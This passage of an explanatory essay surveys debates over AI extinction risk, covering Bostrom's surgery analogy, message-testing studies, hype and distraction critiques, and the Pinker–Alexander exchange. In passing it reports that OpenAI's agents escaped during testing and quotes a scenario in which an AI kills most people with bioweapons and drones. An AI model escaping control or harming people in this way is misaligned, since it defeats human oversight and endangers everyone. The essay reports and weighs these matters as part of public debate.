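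Others attacked the moral premise. One commenter compared it to asking what someone should do if they don't want to die and don't mind killing others to avoid it, and called that attitude "deeply sociopathic". The commenter added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that voters and governments also care much more about living citizens than about possible people in the distant future, and that his earlier papers, which counted those people fully, were even further from how governments behave. The commenter agreed that people care less about the future, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive has a happy life.

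The word "sociopathic" is unfair to the person-affecting view itself. As another participant said, some people who devote much of their lives to helping others sincerely hold this view, because they think helping existing people matters more than creating new happy people. One defender of the paper went further and said that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress. But it is hard to defend combining the view with a measure that counts only the length and quality of people's own lives, because many living people want their grandchildren to have grandchildren, and a person-affecting view can give weight to that wish.

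Several readers asked about other treatments. A heart patient would want to know about drugs before agreeing to an operation, and medicine might slow aging without superintelligence. Bostrom considers this, and says it might make sense to wait fifty years if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, because no more people would die during that wait than now die in ten years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Another reader noted that the model has only two outcomes, long life and sudden death, although a botched operation can also leave a patient alive and in agony.

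### What happens to a short analogy

Kulveit predicted that people would not quote the paper's assumptions but would remember the surgery, the slogan and a vague sense that faster is better. He called this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one that is easier to defend. Here the bold claim is that AI development should speed up, and the modest one is that a calculation with stated assumptions gives a particular result.

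Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said it was true of much of his writing, "alas". He said he had no comparative advantage in being an "on message" communicator, and he suspected that trying much harder to control his message would remove whatever value his work had. Another commenter replied that comparative advantage is a reason to get help from others, and that Bostrom surely knew people who would have helped him frame the paper.

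Häggström is angrier and uses the same castle metaphor. He accepts that the paper is explicit about its limits, but thinks this gives Bostrom a "deniability clause". A philosopher is also responsible for what he chooses to publish first. Häggström has nightmares about the paper reaching policymakers while the analysis that counts future generations is still unwritten.

Both critics have a point about the wording. Bostrom's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if we ignore future generations. The assumptions were also lost, much as Kulveit expected. In May 2026 the podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI advertised its episode *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026) as a conversation about why Bostrom "believes we should keep building, even at the risk of annihilation". Readers had made the opposite simplification after 2014, when they remembered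 the children and the bomb but forgot the advice about determination. Both times, Bostrom had given a careful argument an image that people repeated without the argument.

### The children and the patient

The two images differ on what happens if nobody acts. The children may be safe if they never press the button, but the patient will die without the operation. Bostrom's advice about speed also changed. In 2014 he thought a wiser and more united humanity would put off machine intelligence while it improved its institutions, whereas in several of his 2026 models the best choice is to reach AGI sooner. This change comes mainly from whose lives he counted, not from a lower estimate of the danger. Häggström notes that Bostrom still thinks superintelligence could well cause human extinction. A reader who gives some weight to both moral views should therefore expect to end up somewhere between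 the two answers.

The exam and surgery comparisons are easier to reconcile as advice about attitude, since neither recommends panic or excitement. But a patient can only choose a date and a surgeon, and has no equivalent of the student's studying. Bostrom's models likewise treat the speed of safety research as fixed, although people can change it. With a starting risk of 50 percent, raising the rate of safety progress from 10 to 50 percent a year cuts the best delay from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 3. No choice of launch date in the model helps people alive today nearly as much, so the determination Bostrom recommended in 2014 still matters more than the timing.

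## The case for starting with jobs, children and other present harms

Bostrom's heart patient and the friend about to drink poison both face death, but some people who fear superintelligent AI think a public campaign should begin with present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise campaigners to talk first about harms such as lost jobs. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, but doubt that telling the public so will produce the laws that might prevent it.

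### Why campaigners want salience

In polls, most people favor stronger regulation of AI but rank it low against other problems, so politicians can safely ignore this preference. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that lobbyists and officials settle low-priority issues among themselves, which in President Trump's Washington would mean faster AI development with fewer rules. Politicians have a reason to resist lobbyists when an issue could lose them votes.

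Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion moves policy. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal by a climate communications specialist, contrasts research showing that economic elites dominate American policy with a review that found public opinion matters, especially on salient issues. Both findings can be true if elites get their way mainly when few voters are following the issue. But salience doesn't guarantee new laws. Americans have campaigned intensely for stricter gun laws after school shootings, and Congress has passed very little.

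Trippenbach and colleagues say that three years of extinction warnings have not made AI salient to the public. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in May 2023, but were very few even then. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that search data are volatile. They are also comparing a statement with a death. It would be fairer to compare the death with an incident in which an AI got out of control, but the public had not yet seen a famous one in 2025.

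Trippenbach and colleagues take much of their other evidence from Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, a survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. But 60 percent worried about AI's effect on relationships, 57 percent worried about its effect on jobs, and 69 percent of parents worried that their children might have a romance with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should connect AI to the problems people already care about.

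Accounts of the Seismic survey differ on whether concern about loss of control has fallen. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it among polls in which concern has held steady at around 60 percent. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, says Seismic found a fall from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The survey was taken only once, so the fall must come from a comparison with an earlier poll, which may have asked a different question.

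Seismic also looked for people who were likely to act. Its analysts used software to sort respondents into twenty groups by answers to fifteen questions, then picked five groups that worried about AI and took part in politics. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of them. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and are twice as likely as average to think it could soon do almost their whole job. "World Guardians" are older and richer, feel fairly secure at work, and worry more about future generations and the use of AI in war. Choosing this second group sits awkwardly with their view that people need a personal stake, since World Guardians worry mostly about others.

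### Why extinction might leave people cold

Trippenbach and colleagues draw on psychological research to give three reasons why extinction warnings fail. They call their use of the research "inferential" because they have no experiments showing that the same mechanisms operate when people hear about AI. The research supports some of the reasons much better than others.

The weakest argument is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders cause anxiety, and people cope by defending their self-esteem and the beliefs of their culture. The authors infer that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention, but that most will then dismiss it. The studies they cite are mostly about other things, such as how people judge those who break cultural rules, or what they think of brands. When 21 laboratories jointly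 repeated one of the theory's classic experiments, they found little or no effect. The theory also doesn't clearly predict indifference, since people who defend their way of life when reminded of death might turn against the companies that threaten it.

Two of the authors' examples count against the idea that reminders of death put people off. They list *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilized the public, and the news that set off searches for "AI regulation" was about a boy's death. They attribute the film's success to the fact that millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Those memories may be why nuclear war didn't seem abstract to them, but if reminders of death put people off, the film should still have failed.

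The evidence that people underestimate exponential growth is much better. If you put one grain of wheat on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square after that, you end up with about 18 quintillion grains, far more than most people would guess. Researchers have found this bias even in highly educated people who know about it. Someone who makes this mistake will struggle to believe that AI systems could design better and better successors and reach superintelligence within a few years. But the bias mainly weakens warnings that depend on a timetable, and Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub doesn't depend on one.

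The remaining reason given is that people engage with what affects them personally. The evidence cited is the self-reference effect, which psychologists discovered when they asked people whether adjectives described them and found that people remembered those adjectives better than ones they had considered in other ways. The effect is well established, but it concerns memory, and someone can remember a warning without acting on it.

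Future harms can also feel personal. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. Perhaps warnings about extinction would benefit more from describing specific people than from switching to present harms.

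Some audiences do respond to the subject. People at a Harvard book talk raised their median estimate of existential risk from 50 to 70 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In a pilot study by Wilson, 52 percent of participants became more concerned after reading a three-minute article.

### The message test

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested messages directly to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three for each of six themes. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online, weighting the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. Each respondent saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling on each screen.

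This technique, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), has people choose among messages, because many will call nearly all of them important if asked to rate them one at a time.

The 1,063 respondents saw 15,945 screens in all. With four messages on each, that makes 63,780 appearances, or about 3,540 for each message. The simplest score is the number of times people picked a message as most compelling, minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling, divided by its appearances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message about jobs was the most compelling on 1,200 screens and the least compelling on 500. Its score is

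(1,200 − 500) / 3,540 ≈ +0.20.

If people picked a message about extinction as the most compelling on 650 screens and the least compelling on 1,180, it would score about −0.15. If they chose at random, they would pick each message about 885 times as the most compelling and as often as the least, and it would score zero.

Averaged by theme, the actual results were as follows:

| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded relatively well |
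|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with the least variation between messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Moderate | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Low | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low, mainly because of one message | Ages 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Ages 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

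Messages about children were the second-best theme even among people without children. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but the youngest adults preferred it to two others. The abstract's claim that it did worst "across all demographics" therefore overstates the results.

The differences between groups are less certain than the overall order. If one respondent in eight was between 18 and 24, which is roughly that group's share of American adults, then that age group saw each message only about 440 times, and two themes with similar scores could easily switch places by chance.

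### How much the ranking shows

MaxDiff scores are relative. Every screen produces one winner and one loser, so the scores of the 18 messages must average about zero. Some messages would have scored below zero even if all of them had led people to call their senator. The test therefore shows that these people found extinction messages less compelling than messages about jobs and children, but not that extinction messages fail to move people. It didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or did anything afterwards, and people aren't very good at predicting what will make them act.

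Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction, and a single message can shift a theme's average a lot. The mental health theme did badly largely because of the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that message, the theme's average rises to zero.

The authors wrote the messages themselves, and they work for organizations that campaign on AI: Seismic, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They had good reason to hope that messages about present harms would do best. The result may still be right, but their stake in it makes independent tests more valuable.

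One such test came from Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" in which many people are concerned but few act. The group planned to measure actions, such as signing petitions, as well as intentions. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the resulting preregistered randomized trial, conducted with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, lost jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

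Extinction came last in both countries under two different methods, which makes the finding much more credible. But jobs ranked first in America and well behind the environment in Britain, though the Americans had no environmental messages to choose from. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe suggest why worry about jobs may not lead to action. People cared deeply about their jobs, but they often thought retraining was their own responsibility and rarely saw the threat as a political issue.

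The American test is also more than a year old, and took place nine months before OpenAI's agents escaped and almost eleven months before Jacob Coxon resigned. AI was on more people's minds even before those events. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. That survey covered different countries and asked a different question from Seismic's, so the exact size of the change is unknown.

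Fortune (2026) reported in April that 26 percent of American voters had a positive view of AI and 46 percent a negative one. It attributed the negative views partly to the industry's own predictions. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, for example, had said that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. If Fortune is right, AI executives' talk about jobs has unintentionally worked like the campaign that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend.

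### Whether support carries over

If a campaign about present harms led millions of voters to demand protection for their jobs and children, politicians might respond with retraining programs and age limits for chatbots. Companies could still go on building superintelligence.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the commentator Anton Leicht argued that a popular movement needs demands that stay the same for years, whereas useful AI safety policy changes with the technology. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can measure reductions in the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore expects a movement built on lost jobs or dislike of tech companies to drift towards whichever of its causes is most popular. Some apparent victories could do harm, for instance if companies stopped releasing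 their most advanced models but kept using them internally.

Some organizers think staying out of politics is worse. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that people who don't take part will find their concerns left out. McCoy regards lost jobs, surveillance and data centers as "symptoms" of a single problem, which is that a few unaccountable investors and executives are gathering too much power. That view fits many complaints about AI, but it doesn't fully cover extinction, because a company could be completely accountable to the public and still not know how to control a superintelligence.

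Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the same institutions can address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Outrage over a chatbot's part in a suicide might lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help with both. They compare this with the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a single cause called "the environment". They admit that the process isn't automatic and could stall at age limits and symbolic bans.

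Addressing present harms and keeping AI under human control require some of the same measures. An auditor who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm needs legal powers and access to the company, and so does one who checks whether a model can escape human control. But OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, so a law that covered only released products would have applied too late.

Some evidence suggests that laws can grow beyond the harm that prompted them. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had promoted. The Online Safety Act that followed covers much more than that, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. More than half a million people signed a petition against the act, but Parliament debated repealing it and refused. Concern for children can therefore create broad institutions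 and sustain them, although these have spread from one online harm to others and not yet to loss of control over AI.

In its 2025 session, California passed a law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. New York and Illinois later passed their own laws on advanced AI. These laws are consistent with carry-over, but the two California laws may have had different supporters. The entrepreneur who assembled these cases calls carry-over "unproven".

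A better example is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 against a federal freeze on state AI laws. Leicht credits popular opposition, which Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn helped to voice. Few of those opponents were probably thinking mainly about extinction, but they preserved the states' freedom to pass laws about it. People with different concerns could oppose the freeze together because it threatened all their goals. Getting the same people to agree on a treaty limiting superintelligence would be much harder.

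Campaigns against data centers might help even if the people involved don't agree on goals. The same entrepreneur says that more than 800 American community groups oppose data centers, and that local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. Residents who object to the noise and the electricity bills may slow the growth of computing power, unless the companies build somewhere else.

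### What supporters might find out

A parent who joins a campaign about chatbots may later learn that its organizers are mainly worried about extinction. She might reasonably feel that they used her concern for her children to recruit her. Yudkowsky and Soares would object to such a campaign because it isn't candid, even if nobody ever found out.

Leicht worries that officials may discount activists if it emerges that AI safety donors organized them, and may also discount people who had opposed AI on their own initiative. Politicians pay attention to a few thousand activists because they take them as a sign of a much wider mood. Opponents of the campaigns already read the research on messaging. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* cites a British group's message tests as a reason to expect a "flood" of arguments about warfare and the environment, now that the argument about extinction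 has failed.

A commenter on the entrepreneur's post who considered extinction risk "massively overblown" refused to join a movement solely about it, but would join one about harms plainly visible now. People like this are the strategy's best potential recruits, but they would also be the angriest if they felt misled.

Whether people who join a campaign over present harms have been misled depends on what they sign. Someone who signs a petition for safety tests on chatbots, and gets the tests, has little reason to complain if the organizer also had other motives. She does have reason to complain if the organizer then counts her signature as support for a ban on superintelligence.

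Leicht would avoid the problem by having separate groups campaign only on what their own members care about. His example is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material, and he suggests similar groups for workers and artists. These groups would have no hidden agenda for members to discover, but someone else would still have to make the case about extinction.

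The other honest option is an open coalition. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends working with unions, churches and other movements on shared goals while telling them plainly what the AI safety movement wants. This openness needn't dampen the partners' own concerns. In an experiment reported in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, stories of future catastrophe didn't distract people from present dangers.

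Finding a demand that everyone can share is harder. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that striking Hollywood writers, neighbors of a data center and researchers who write about the singularity have little in common. But in February 2026, PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, and Pull the Plug, which campaigns on existing harms, held a joint protest march in London. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the turnout at around 300, split evenly between the two groups.

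## The case that extinction warnings are hype or a distraction

Campaigners who prefer to talk first about AI's effects on jobs and children mostly accept that AI could cause human extinction. Other critics want people to stop giving extinction warnings, or at least to stop taking them at face value. They argue that the warnings advertise AI, draw attention away from existing harms, and help large companies win favorable rules, and that the argument behind the warnings is wrong. Critics often make several of these charges in the same article.

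Only the last of these arguments is about whether the warnings are true. A warning could be correct even if it raised a company's share price, crowded out other news, and led to a law that suits the company.

### Warnings as advertising

Coxon had written that the fear inside the labs was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product. He argues that AI companies have bet enormous sums on people using AI throughout their working and private lives, so they need investors and customers to think it is extraordinarily powerful. Nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization, and an AI that can do that, he writes, "can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or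 not".

Evidence that Coxon or Amodei is sincere therefore doesn't refute Serazio. But his argument does require that the warnings help sales, and he offers little evidence that they do. Lennard (2026), a critic of the industry, acknowledges in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI stocks fell in the days around the September warnings, though a few days of share prices are weak evidence either way. Still, pesticide makers don't advertise that their product might poison the whole country, and a firm choosing payroll software presumably wants to hear that it is reliable.

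A cruder version of the charge is that the industry made the story up. The science writer Philip Ball comes close to this in his *Prospect* piece *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he says the public has been "groomed for years" to accept the industry's account of its own product. But he also says the warnings are nothing new, and mentions Stephen Hawking and Bostrom's 2014 book. Neither man was selling AI, and the book came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Amodei says he was working on AI's risks by 2016, well before he had Anthropic to promote.

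Many of the people who warn about AI also have nothing to gain from its sales. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon gave up his job. Yudkowsky and Soares want to outlaw the product. Authors and nonprofits can profit from alarm through book sales and donations, but that gives them no reason to exaggerate how well AI will handle everyday tasks.

The companies may still have used a fear they didn't invent to their advantage. James O'Sullivan (2025), who lectures on digital humanities in Cork, says in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that by talking about catastrophe, people who build AI cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", whom everyone else must fund and trust. This explains better than the comparison with advertising why a company might warn about its own product. It is also a good reason not to leave safety to the companies, a position many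 people who warn about extinction share.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Lennard doesn't want to guess what tech billionaires believe. She argues that, whatever they believe, talk of extinction is a "highly convenient" way to avoid the known harms of AI, such as its use in war. She finds the timing suspicious because the September warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. But opposition to data centers grew over years in which extinction warnings were already common, so the warnings can't have suppressed it very effectively.

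O'Sullivan thinks some people are being forgotten, such as an Amazon warehouse worker whose movements are dictated by an algorithm. He argues that governments have followed the rhetoric about extinction. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labor and discrimination but put its strongest obligations on developers of very large models. Britain set up a task force that focused on extreme risks.

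In Britain, a group of peers, MPs and the Bishop of Hereford recently asked the prime minister to ban superintelligence. M. F. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, compares them to the archbishop who announced in 1014 that the world was nearing its end, while ordinary people were busy dealing with local warlords. He points out that AI had not come up in surveys that ask Britons to name the country's problems without prompting them. This weakens the charge that extinction warnings are a distraction. A risk that voters rarely think about can't have displaced their other worries, so if the warnings have distracted anyone, it must be politicians and journalists.

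A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called for people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In response, the philosopher Huw Price asks in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks. He argues that any sensible regulation of AI has to deal with both, and that ignoring either would be a handicap. He admits that time and money are limited. Concern about one kind of risk could therefore still come at the expense of the other, though whether it does is an empirical question.

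### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

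The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. If extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate those harms lower.

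The table gives the effects of reading about existential risk:

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
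| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if no headline had any effect, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

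The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They didn't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they made people rate AI as more capable of causing such harms. Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The only result that supports the critics is the 0.42-point drop in the second study, which just misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate all the statements instead of one per category, so chance is the most likely explanation. But only the second study had British participants, so the third does not rule out that Britons react differently.

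Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. They may not have taken the catastrophe very literally. It would be useful to know whether people who really believe they may die within ten years still worry much about biased hiring software.

Hoes described the fear of extinction as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. Mowshowitz, in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, found the phrase obnoxious but pointed out that any bias it revealed ran against the finding, which makes the result more credible. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Gilardi said that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

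These experiments don't fully settle the charge that extinction warnings are a distraction, because they measure what individuals think after reading a few headlines. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but editors, foundations and legislatures have to divide limited space, money and time between them. Most of what Lennard and O'Sullivan complain about happens in those institutions.

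The evidence from institutions is mixed. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. But donors kept funding work on present harms after the warnings became prominent that year. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, and that November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Without the extinction warnings, donors might have given more, or they might have given less, since the warnings may have drawn their attention to AI in general.

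### Whether the warnings help big companies

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic since at least October 2025 of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Fortune (2026) explained in August that the alleged strategy is to frighten the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate competing startups and free, downloadable models.

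Sacks was more specific about Amodei's November plan, which includes independent audits and evaluators who work inside the labs. According to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), he called these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single family of models. He said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The economics are sound, since compliance costs of $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion and all of it at one that brings in $20 million.

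Lawmakers can solve that problem by exempting small companies. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California bill that made the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols, and Amodei points out that it exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. But VandeHei and Allen note that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anybody can download and strip of safeguards. Exempting those models leaves a gap in the law. Closing it would burden small developers, and legislators would face this difficulty even if Anthropic had nothing to gain.

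Amodei's proposals don't obviously favor his company. The 60-to-90-day wait he proposes would hurt the leading company more than its rivals if they could use the time to catch up. If all the rivals had to wait too, the leader might keep its lead more easily than in an open race.

People who share Sacks's suspicion of the big labs don't necessarily share his dislike of regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf also doesn't want Amodei to set the pace, and notes that Anthropic boasts of a $30 trillion potential market. Sacks thought the fears were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The danger of regulatory capture is a good reason to be careful about who writes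 a law, but it does much less to justify having no law.

Sacks and O'Sullivan also disagree about what the companies want. O'Sullivan says the role of guardian requires "minimal regulation", while Sacks says the warnings are meant to bring about strict regulation. Both could be right only if the companies want minimal regulation for themselves and strict regulation for everyone else.

So far the AI companies have gained little legislation or goodwill. VandeHei and Allen observed that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that the AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability". A company whose only aim was to please Washington would probably have tried something else by now, although the lack of success doesn't rule out a scheme.

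Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks went further in September and suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated". Others have made a similar accusation against his side. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected over 10,000 tweets attacking people who warn about AI and sorted them into nine lines of attack, all of which spiked after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

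Johnston concedes that well-funded groups also back the people who warn about AI, and he found critics with no known links to the industry. His keyword searches show who repeated the attacks, but not whether anyone coordinated them. A stake in AI doesn't refute an investor's charge of hype, just as Amodei's stake in Anthropic doesn't refute his warnings.

### Whether the argument is wrong

If the argument that AI could cause extinction is bad enough, it is irresponsible to frighten people with it, whatever the motive. Ball thinks journalists have been too deferential to the people who make this argument. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September that a chance of extinction above 10 percent was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball would like interviewers to ask why someone who builds AI should be an authority on what it will do to humanity. That is a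 reasonable question, since AI's effect on humanity depends partly on politics, economics and war. But he says the real counterargument is about framing, not "the numbers or probabilities", and the probability could still be 10 percent even if the framing were self-serving.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker criticizes the reasoning behind extinction warnings. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as calling the discussions "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and "real AI". He argues that people who fear extinction start with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another".

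The objection that extinction arguments need many assumptions works well against anyone who is nearly certain of doom. Suppose an argument needs six independent assumptions, each with a 70 percent chance of being true. The chance that all six are true is 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 12 percent, which is much lower than most people would guess from how plausible each step sounds. But 12 percent is roughly the risk that Hubinger and Hinton estimate. For the same argument to yield a risk of one in a million, each assumption would need to have only a 10 percent chance of being true. There may also be other routes to the same disaster that need different assumptions.

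Price's slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's management was aiming for a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the chance at about one in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests starting from the safety standard of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights. By that standard, anyone who wants to set aside the risk from AI should be extremely confident that it is tiny. Price doubts that the editors of *Nature* could have been that confident when distinguished researchers in the field disagreed with them.

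The usual reply is that such a principle would forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a bad enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His answer depends on those probabilities being meaningful, and Pinker doesn't think they are. Even if Price is right, his principle supports investigating the danger and taking precautions, but it doesn't justify speaking as though the disaster were likely.

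### Alexander and Pinker

In the fall of 2026, Pinker publicly debated this with Scott Alexander, the blogger who had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argued nearly as much about each other's manners as about AI.

Alexander began the exchange on 20 September with a post on X. He said Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a debate "anywhere, anytime". He also accused Pinker of saying, or helping others say, that people fear AI only because they are male, or that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy.

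Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He compared himself to a duelist who fires into the ground, and said that formal debates were "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He apologized for any unintended offense and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity. But he stood by calling most doomsday scenarios "preposterous", arguing that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

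Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had proposed one because California law forbids duels. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", and imagined reading it aloud to him on stage, asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence and watching him squirm.

Pinker used those two words as the heading for the opening of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), his long reply of 23 November. Under it he quoted the most lurid paragraph of "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander helped write, in which an AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons and drones "mop up" the survivors. He noted that 2027 was six weeks away. But that paragraph puts the killings in mid-2030, so the start of 2027 won't test that part of the forecast.

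Pinker is right that calling an idea preposterous doesn't have to insult anyone. But calling it that also implies that readers needn't examine it, and the remarks about people's sex or lifestyles, if Alexander describes them fairly, target people rather than ideas. Alexander was more honest about his temper. He did answer Pinker's arguments before turning to his honor, though a reader who sees the duel first might well doubt that he wants to be fair.

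Their main substantive disagreement is about intelligence. Pinker thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity that can keep increasing until it becomes omniscience. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

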